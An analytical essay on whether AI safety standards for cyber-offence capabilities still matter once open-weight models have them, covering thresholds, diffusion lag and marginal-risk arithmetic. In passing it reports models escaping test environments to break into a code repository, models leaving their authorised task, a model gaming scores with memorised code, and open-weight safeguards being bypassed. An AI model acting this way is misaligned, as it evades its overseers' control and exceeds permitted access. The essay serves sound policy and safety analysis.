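# Whether a standard for a dangerous AI capability matters once the capability already exists

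## What does it mean to say that a dangerous capability already exists?

A safety standard for artificial intelligence is any rule, legal or voluntary, on how people may develop, secure, release or use a dangerous capability. Governments have written some of these rules, and AI developers have written many more for themselves. Under most of them, the developer tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding someone through making a biological weapon, and takes stronger precautions if the model has it. Developers began adopting this approach in 2023, when their models still fell well short of such abilities. By late 2026, their models no longer fell well short in at least one area, software security.

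A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to identify 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as high severity. Markovic's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that a single run costing $1.2 million produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, along with a patch for each. Outsiders have so far verified little of this, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased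 AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) describes a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic that built five working chains of exploits against major browsers and operating systems in laboratory tests.

The claim that a dangerous capability already exists can describe several different situations. For example, OpenAI lets only security teams it has vetted use GPT-6 Cyber, and a legislator might propose making such vetting compulsory. A colleague might object that the law would achieve nothing because Z.ai, a Chinese company, has already published a model that is good at building exploits and that anyone can download. The colleague may be right, but the objection combines three separate arguments.

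### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a standard requires stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They also monitor what users do, limit who gets access, and guard the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

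OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines "Critical", the company's highest cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most developers test, in some form, whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have.

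The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats measuring a model's ability as a compromise between measuring its training computation and estimating the harm it could cause. Training computation is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. The probability and size of the resulting harm would be the right thing to measure, but nobody can yet estimate them reliably. The Forum acknowledges that an ability test can miss how people will use the system after release. Such a test also leaves out what other systems those people could use instead, and most of the dispute about late standards is about that omission.

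Thresholds are used in if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, explains that under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer whose model has that ability may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both should not even keep the model. Both safeguards are needed because someone who obtains the weights can undo the model's refusal training. Part of the appeal of if-then commitments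 was political, because people who disagreed about whether such a model was two years away or fifty could still agree on what to do if one arrived.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links thresholds to safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and a company piloted the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025, of which nine contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define tiers of risk.

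In the early years the "then" half hardly mattered, because developers justified releases by showing that their models lacked the dangerous capability. Early in 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported the worry that this argument would soon stop working. Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that a capable model cannot do harm when closely monitored, which is harder to show.

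The "if" is also ambiguous. Karnofsky's wording concerns a model, so it applies to the fiftieth model with the ability exactly as it applies to the first. But it is easily read as a condition about the world that is met once, when the first model gains the ability. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leans towards this second reading. It lists behaviour that people in 2020 might have named as a reason to stop, observes that AI models have since done or nearly done all of it, and concludes that companies should pause now. Someone who thinks the standard has expired may be reading the "if" the same way and drawing the opposite conclusion.

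### Five stages of existence

A standard can act on a dangerous capability at six points: model training, theft of model weights, release decisions, access, use, and the defence of likely targets. How many of these points remain depends on how far the capability has spread.

| Stage | What a standard can still act on | What has slipped out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shown inside one company | All six points, with one developer to deal with | Nothing except the secret that it is possible |
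| Offered to the public with safeguards | Further training, theft, withdrawal, access, use, defence | The choice to keep the model in-house |
| Held by several companies | The same points, at every company | Control through a single developer |
| Released as open weights | Training and release of later models, hosting services, unlawful use, defence | Theft, access and recall for the published model |
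| Cheap enough for a small group to run or reproduce | Unlawful use, defence, perhaps suppliers of computing power | Reliance on a few identifiable developers |

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 belongs in the top row. The company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released to customers. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing as well as in use.

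Once a model is available to the public, its safeguards determine how much of its ability each person can use. In OpenAI's tests, its public model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work, while a sister model for vetted professionals responded to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Developers can also give vetted users access before offering a model to the public. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

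The stages can come close together. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Every earlier model the paper lists had failed. Both models date from April 2026, so a second company had the capability almost as soon as the first. The simulation has no active defenders, however, which makes any attacker look more capable than it would be against a defended network.

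Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and then published them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but there is a more serious problem that doesn't depend on their figures. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the power to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

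A model with open weights can still be expensive to use. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixes reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work backwards from those fixes to the flaws. The model built a working attack on each of six successive Firefox releases, at about $1,000 of computing per release. But the whole Firefox effort, including experiments and building a test environment, cost over $100,000, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome browser produced nothing. Epoch AI was also using a model that Z.ai had already trained. Reproducing one from scratch would be much harder, and the experiment did not attempt it.

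The contrast between Firefox and Chrome affects what "exists" means, because cyber capability consists of abilities of increasing difficulty, which can be at different stages at the same time. In November 2026, a small group with some money could attack Firefox by using its published fixes. Any abilities GPT-6 Cyber has beyond that were available only to vetted customers. Anyone who says that "the capability" already exists therefore needs to specify which ability they mean.

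Anterola and colleagues offer a simple way to see why the stage matters as well as the rung. For each route of attack they estimate expected yearly harm as

harm = s × N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that one succeeds, h the damage from a success, and s the exposure that comes with the form of release. They set s at 1 for a model that the public can query on the developer's servers. Vetting pushes it below 1, and open weights can push it above. On their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview under $1 billion a year. The authors chose the inputs by their own judgement and call the results illustrative, so the 1.5% deserves little trust. The structure is more useful than the number: one and the same model can be tolerable in a few hands and intolerable in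 everyone's.

### Misuse, and what a model does unasked

Frameworks cover both people who use AI to do harm and AI systems that cause harm on their own. OpenAI's thresholds, as quoted by METR, concern what a system might help someone do "or might be able to do on its own". Google DeepMind lists misuse separately from misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developers did not intend.

The same skill can appear under both. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their internal test environments and broke into part of a major online code repository, according to trade press reports cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI later added a simulation of the episode to GPT-6 Cyber's training. International Business Times reports that in OpenAI's own tests, run without special safety instructions, the new model went outside its authorised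 task in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

Containment, monitoring during training, and training the model to stay within its instructions all help when a model might cause harm without being asked. Training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help in that case because nobody has made a request, and vetting customers doesn't help if the model escapes before it has customers. The objections that follow mostly concern human attackers, so they need to be examined separately wherever a standard covers what a model does by itself.

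### Three objections

According to the replacement objection, a safeguard prevents harm only when the person it turns away cannot get equivalent help elsewhere. If OpenAI's model refuses an attacker who then downloads GLM-5.3, the victim is no better off. OpenAI has lost business, honest users have put up with refusals, and a less careful company has gained customers and influence. Developers have conceded much of this premise. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, that the framework would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Someone who makes this objection can accept that every company follows its rules but deny that this reduces total harm. That is a question about marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline.

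The non-compliance objection, "only the law-abiding obey", concerns a standard's power to direct conduct. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that Google has observed state-backed groups and criminals adopting AI throughout their operations, including frameworks that coordinate several AI agents in real attacks. Such groups will not apply honestly for vetted access, so its limits fall on the defenders who do. Some security researchers already complain, according to reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, that restrictions on OpenAI's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who strip the safeguards from open-weight models. On this view, a standard not only fails to stop attackers but also weakens the defenders who follow it. Developers can also avoid strict limits under California's law, which penalises a company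 for departing from its own framework, by writing a weak one.

Saying that a capability already exists can also mean that it has spread and "cannot be called back". Every control over access assumes that the capability sits on servers that somebody can lock. John Gallagher, an executive at the security firm Viakoo, says in SecureWorld's *Alert* that governments and large organisations once held dangerous technology closely, but "those days are past". His firm sells security products, but the argument doesn't depend on his word. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, so a late rule comes after copies have been made, and one lapse anywhere undoes years of restraint everywhere else. This puts in doubt whether a standard can serve as containment, which means keeping a capability within bounds over time.

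People tend to make all three objections together, but each can be true when the others are false. A rival that lawfully sells a model without safeguards is enough for replacement, even if no one breaks a rule and no weights leak. If the world had only one supplier and its weights were secure, a customer who lied about his purposes could still get past the vetting. And even if every developer signed a common standard and kept to it, the downloaded copies of GLM-5.3 would remain.

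## How quickly does a capability spread after the first model has it?

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in any model and its availability to some wider group. It depends heavily on the group. In 2026, people willing to use a downloadable model waited roughly four to seven months for cyber abilities that closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, already had. By most estimates, a small group training an equivalent model from scratch would have waited years. A spy with a copy of the weights would not have had to wait. A standard can slow some of these routes much more than others.

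### Four routes

A capability most commonly spreads when a second developer works out how to produce it. Once the first model exists, other developers know that the effort can succeed, and no rule can undo that knowledge. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a benchmark called WeirdML, found that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4's ability. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, followed four months later, although it did not fully catch up.

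A capability can sometimes spread without anyone training a stronger model, through a better harness, which is the software that runs a model's tools and coordinates its work. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the Czech company Aisle used a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the results of Anthropic's Mythos in finding vulnerabilities, though not necessarily in exploiting them. A standard that binds only the leading developer doesn't stop other companies from training stronger models or building better harnesses. A standard that bound every company able to afford the training could slow it, and there are few such companies as long as training is expensive. It would still miss a small firm that writes a better harness for a model it already has.

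Distillation, in which a follower sends a leading developer's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, is cheaper than developing the same capability independently. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models made this way without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but can look comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, and gave the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as his example. A standard can have some effect here because the follower needs answers from the leader's servers. The leader can limit accounts, watch for bulk querying, or keep the model in-house so that outsiders can't query it at all.

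Theft is the fastest way for a capability to spread, because the thief gets the full capability without paying for training. A standard can require strong protection of the weights, but that protection helps only if it is in place before the theft. Published measurements of the diffusion lag would also miss a theft, because they track models that developers have released openly, and a government that had stolen a model would be unlikely to publish it. The figures below therefore don't show how long a capable intelligence service would have to wait.

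When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone else gains access to its capabilities at once. The gap between a model's launch and the publication of its weights can be very short. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can choose to lengthen this gap, and a standard could require it to. American policy has mostly not addressed open release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently not open ones.

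The leading developer's standard can slow distillation and theft. Reproduction and open release depend on what other developers do, so slowing them requires a standard that those developers also accept.

### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag of open-weight models, researchers usually take an open model's score and look up when a closed model first scored as high. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as

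lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability, the level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months are the age of the ability that open models had just acquired. How long they would need to get from 51 to 60 is a different question, and the formula doesn't answer it.

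The groups that have measured the lag used different tests. Epoch AI's index merges many benchmarks of general ability into one score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber ability. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that need an expert. It also gave models ten runs at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview completed in April. Lyptus Research, whose work The Decoder reported, used 291 offensive cyber tasks to estimate how long a task each model could handle, measured by the time a human would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index for cyber ability.

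| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, releases of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, 2026 | Cyber, by length of task | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
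| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, simulated networks | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber, for GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. In the data behind the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI gives the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, which is wider than the average 8-point gap between open and closed models. Only eight of AISI's 70 tasks were expert-level, and AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to them. The table also measures the lag from release to release. Closed developers have a capability in-house before they release it, so the lag from the capability's first appearance is longer than the table suggests.

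AISI's two figures come from broadly similar tests and suggest that the cyber lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's later, longer figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't show that the lag widened again. Lyptus also found that the length of task the leading models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which happens to equal its estimate of the lag. By those estimates, the best open model could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

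### Why some tests find almost no gap

Wired reported on 9 November 2026 that open models nearly matched closed ones at breaking into simulated networks in tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. In one scenario, a model had to enter a company's network through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network to reach a second company's. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the goals, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

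The gap was wider than those totals suggest in the harder scenario, where OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 goals (87%) and DeepSeek's reached 21 (68%). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the totals, 81% for OpenAI and 73% for DeepSeek, as averages over the two tests. If both tests count equally, DeepSeek must have scored slightly higher in the easier scenario, about 78% to 75%. The closed OpenAI model in this comparison was not the newer GPT-6 Cyber.

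A newer test supports this. On 23 November the Israeli firm A Security published a comparison of seven models, each running the firm's own four-agent system against web applications built with planted flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run and that GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did better. A Security sells AI security products, and every model relied on its harness for part of the work, which tends to shrink the differences between them.

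The gap reappears on harder tasks. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The worst outcome of such a flaw is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Despite its lower average, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

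Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the end of August, and Anthropic ran the model 410 times on the same Chrome benchmark. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of its attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on this one test an open model nearly matched it in less than five months. Barry's broader index suggests a longer lag of six to seven months, which would place GLM-5.3 level with models from January or February, before Mythos Preview was public. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at writing exploits and weaker at the rest of an attack. Tests by the security company Irregular are consistent with this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way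 to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 attack scenarios, and that code it had memorised can inflate its scores elsewhere.

Closed models, meanwhile, kept improving. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network hardened by experts. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* adds that AISI thinks comparable abilities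 may appear in open-weight models in 2027. If the earlier lag of four to seven months held, they would appear between April and July, but AISI warned when it published that figure that it was not a prediction of whether open models would replicate sudden jumps.

### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that a dollar buys more useful training each year because chips get cheaper and developers find better methods. They use this rise in compute efficiency to explain why old capabilities spread while new ones appear in the most advanced models.

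The access effect is that more groups can afford to train a model to any fixed level of performance. The performance effect is that every group, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money. Suppose a leader spends $100 million and a small group spends $100,000. If efficiency triples, the small group can train a model that would previously have cost $300,000, and the leader one that would have cost $300 million. The small group has gained a new ability, but the leader still has a thousand times as much effective computation. That ratio grows if leaders increase their spending faster than followers.

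The authors conclude that large investors will usually encounter a dangerous capability first, so it is especially important that they test for it and decide carefully about release. They also expect the capability to become widely available later. If a capability threshold marks a fixed level of ability, more developers cross it each year, many of them small and hard to supervise. But the next dangerous ability is likely to appear at one of a few large companies again, so a standard adopted too late for the present ability may still be early for the next.

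However, the leader's advantage does not always make others safer. If a less skilful model can break into a hospital's computers, OpenAI's much more skilful model helps the hospital only if someone uses it to protect those computers.

### How long a small group must wait

The access effect gives a rough waiting time. Suppose a capability first costs C to train and that the cost falls by a factor g every year. After t years the cost is C divided by g^t. A group with budget B can afford the training once that cost has fallen to B, which happens after

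T = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

years. For a model that first cost $100 million, the waits are as follows.

| Budget | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.1 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The wait depends only on the logarithm of the budget, so a group ten times poorer waits a fixed number of years longer, not ten times as long. The result is much more sensitive to g, which nobody knows well.

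Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to fourteen. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, rounded here to g = 3. The fast end of the range gives 5.3, and falling chip prices could bring that to about 6. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suggested that the factor might be far higher. He estimated how fast the computation falls for a level that some developer has already reached, which is closer to the follower's situation.

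Two models in Epoch AI's data show why estimates can differ so much. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores within two points of GPT-5, released the previous August, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of the training computation. This apparently very rapid progress is hard to interpret, partly because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. A comparison across companies also mixes better methods with differences in how freely each company uses computation and with whatever the follower learned from the leader's outputs.

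In the formula, C covers the training run but not salaries, failed experiments or data, so real groups would wait longer. A group whose budget grows would wait less. g comes from tests of general ability, but cyber skill could become cheaper at a different rate.

All these waits apply to a group that trains its own model. Once one developer publishes the weights of an equivalent model, nobody else needs to train one. If L is the time until that release, the wait is the shorter of T and L. With L at four to seven months, the group with $100,000 waits about half a year instead of 6.3 years at g = 3. Even at g = 60, the release shortens its wait by more than a year. But for a group with $10 million at g = 60, T is already about seven months, so the release makes little difference.

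The measured lag therefore seems to depend on a handful of companies that can afford large training runs, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, choosing to publish their models. If they stopped publishing their most capable models, small groups would have only their own budgets and whatever is already public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best performance of a year or less before, but small groups can use those models only if someone releases them.

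### From a download to an attack

A person who has downloaded a dangerous model still has to run it, know what to ask, get results that work, and in some fields obtain physical materials before they can harm anyone with it.

The cost of running a model is now a weak barrier to cyber attacks. AISI found that, at advertised prices, a full-length run against one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for models on someone else's servers. A user who wants to hide their activity from outsiders has to rent or own suitable machines. Epoch AI's Firefox project also showed that a successful run is only part of the total cost.

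Skill matters more. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's work, $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention, but the researchers involved knew which flaws to give the model and could recognise a working result. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit steals files from anyone who visits a malicious page, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the attacker still has to put up such a page and people have to visit it.

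How much a model's unreliability hinders an attacker depends on the target. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or about one in eight. An attacker working on a copy of the browser at home can fail seven times with little consequence and use the eighth result. An attacker who fails seven times inside a company's network may set off alarms, which The Last Ones does not penalize. In June 2026, shortly after GLM-5.2 appeared, a consultant at GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards, but that much of the AI-written malware found in real use was not very good.

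Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". By the end of the month he largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly overhaul of how the industry maintains software. The disclosures don't show whether he was right, because they can reflect defenders' work as much as attackers', and neither group has to say which model it used.

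Physical materials matter much more in biology than in software, where an attacker needs little beyond the exploit itself. Someone with good instructions for making a pathogen still needs the starting materials, equipment and practical skill to carry them out, and downloading a model sooner doesn't provide these. AISI cautions against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities, so its figure of four to seven months is not an estimate of the time until an open model can help someone make a biological weapon, let alone until someone succeeds.

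## Does a safeguard on one model help if another model lacks it?

Once anyone can download a model that is nearly as good at some attack as the best closed models, a closed model's refusal protects the victim only if the attacker doesn't use the downloadable model or does worse with it. How much the refusal still reduces marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison. It also depends on whether the harm requires someone to seek out a model, because accidents and unauthorised actions by the models themselves don't.

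### Added risk compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk open-weight models add beyond an existing baseline, such as older technology or closed models. They thought much of the research at the time had skipped this question. One team, for example, had shown that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was on the public internet.

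Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They also analysed two threats. They judged the added risk of fake sexual images of real people considerable, because open image models had made it much easier for unskilled people to do what others had long done in Photoshop. They judged the added risk from finding software vulnerabilities low, because they knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the work with an open model, and other automated tools had existed for years.

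The judgement about vulnerabilities dates from February 2024, and the models of 2026 have made it outdated. But its authors stated their assumptions, which were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically, so later readers know what to recheck.

Developers don't agree on a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists human performance, the world at some earlier date, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reduces the choice to two: a pre-AI baseline, which leaves out modern AI or includes only the technology of a fixed year such as 2023, and a post-AI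 baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which one applied.

The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose that a type of attack does 100 units of harm a year without modern AI, and that each new model raises the harm by 5%. After twenty models, the harm is 100 × 1.05^20, or about 265. Each release added only 5% when measured against the models already available, but harm is now 165% above its pre-AI level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce this kind of exponential growth. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the gradual increase "risk creep".

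The twentieth developer can fairly reply that it didn't release the other nineteen models. If it held its own back, the harm would be 253 instead of 265. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both calculations are correct. A developer can use the post-AI figure to see what its own decision would change, while a government, which may be able to restrain all twenty developers, can use the pre-AI figure to judge whether the total has become too high. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to bring the total down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

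Older industries often set an absolute limit instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does have a comparative rule, but it requires a new system to be "globally at least as good" as the existing state of the art, so one careless operator doesn't lower the requirement for everyone else.

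A post-AI baseline is an especially unreliable reason for publishing a model's weights. Even if a closed model already offers the same ability, its owner can later withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, but nobody can withdraw the published copies. A release that adds no risk at first could therefore become the only unguarded source of the ability within months.

### The case for dropping the safeguard

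According to the replacement argument, a model that refuses an attacker is like a pharmacist who refuses to sell a poison the customer can buy next door.

Refusals also have drawbacks beyond lost business and the inconvenience to honest users. Money spent on detecting dangerous requests can't go towards repairing vulnerable software, which would protect a victim whichever model the attacker used. A refused attacker may also switch to an open model on a rented machine. The developer then loses the chance to monitor the attacker on its own servers and perhaps warn the intended victim.

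People who favour strict rules accept part of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) grants that a model adds minimal risk if it only has abilities that are already cheap and accessible. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* and recommend placing defences against misuse mainly outside models. They still see some use in training models to refuse, and they make exceptions for a few kinds of output that are harmful however they are used.

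A safeguard on one model doesn't help if every attacker switches to a model that lacks it and that model works equally well for them. It is much less clear whether the safeguard helps if only most attackers switch and the other model works fairly well for them.

### The arithmetic of switching

Suppose that a safeguard on model A stops everyone who tries to use A for an attack. A share s of these people switch to model B, which has no safeguard, and on B they are v times as successful as they would have been on A. The harm that remains is s·v of the original, so the safeguard prevents a share of

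1 − s·v

If 80% switch to B and are half as successful there, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the harm remains, so the safeguard prevents 60%. If everyone switches and B works just as well, s and v are both 1 and the safeguard prevents nothing.

| Share who switch | v = 0 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.9 | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| s = 0.8 | 100% | 60% | 28% | 20% |
| s = 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

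The safeguard becomes nearly worthless only when v and s are both close to 1. Someone who shows that an open model is 90% as good as a closed one has established v but still needs to estimate s.

The Chrome tests in the previous section give a rough idea of v. For Kimi K3, which gained full control through none of the flaws, v was zero. For GLM-5.3, whose weights came out about six weeks after Kimi K3's launch, v was about 0.9 against Mythos Preview, if both models had the same number of attempts. Against closed models newer than Mythos Preview, v would probably have been lower. So v depends on the task and the two models compared, and it can change within weeks.

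There seem to be no good measurements of s, and it surely varies between attackers. It also matters who does the damage. Suppose that skilled attackers make up a fifth of misusers but cause four-fifths of the harm. All of them switch, with v at 0.9. Only 30% of the unskilled switch, with v at 0.5. The safeguard then prevents

0.8 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.15) = 25%

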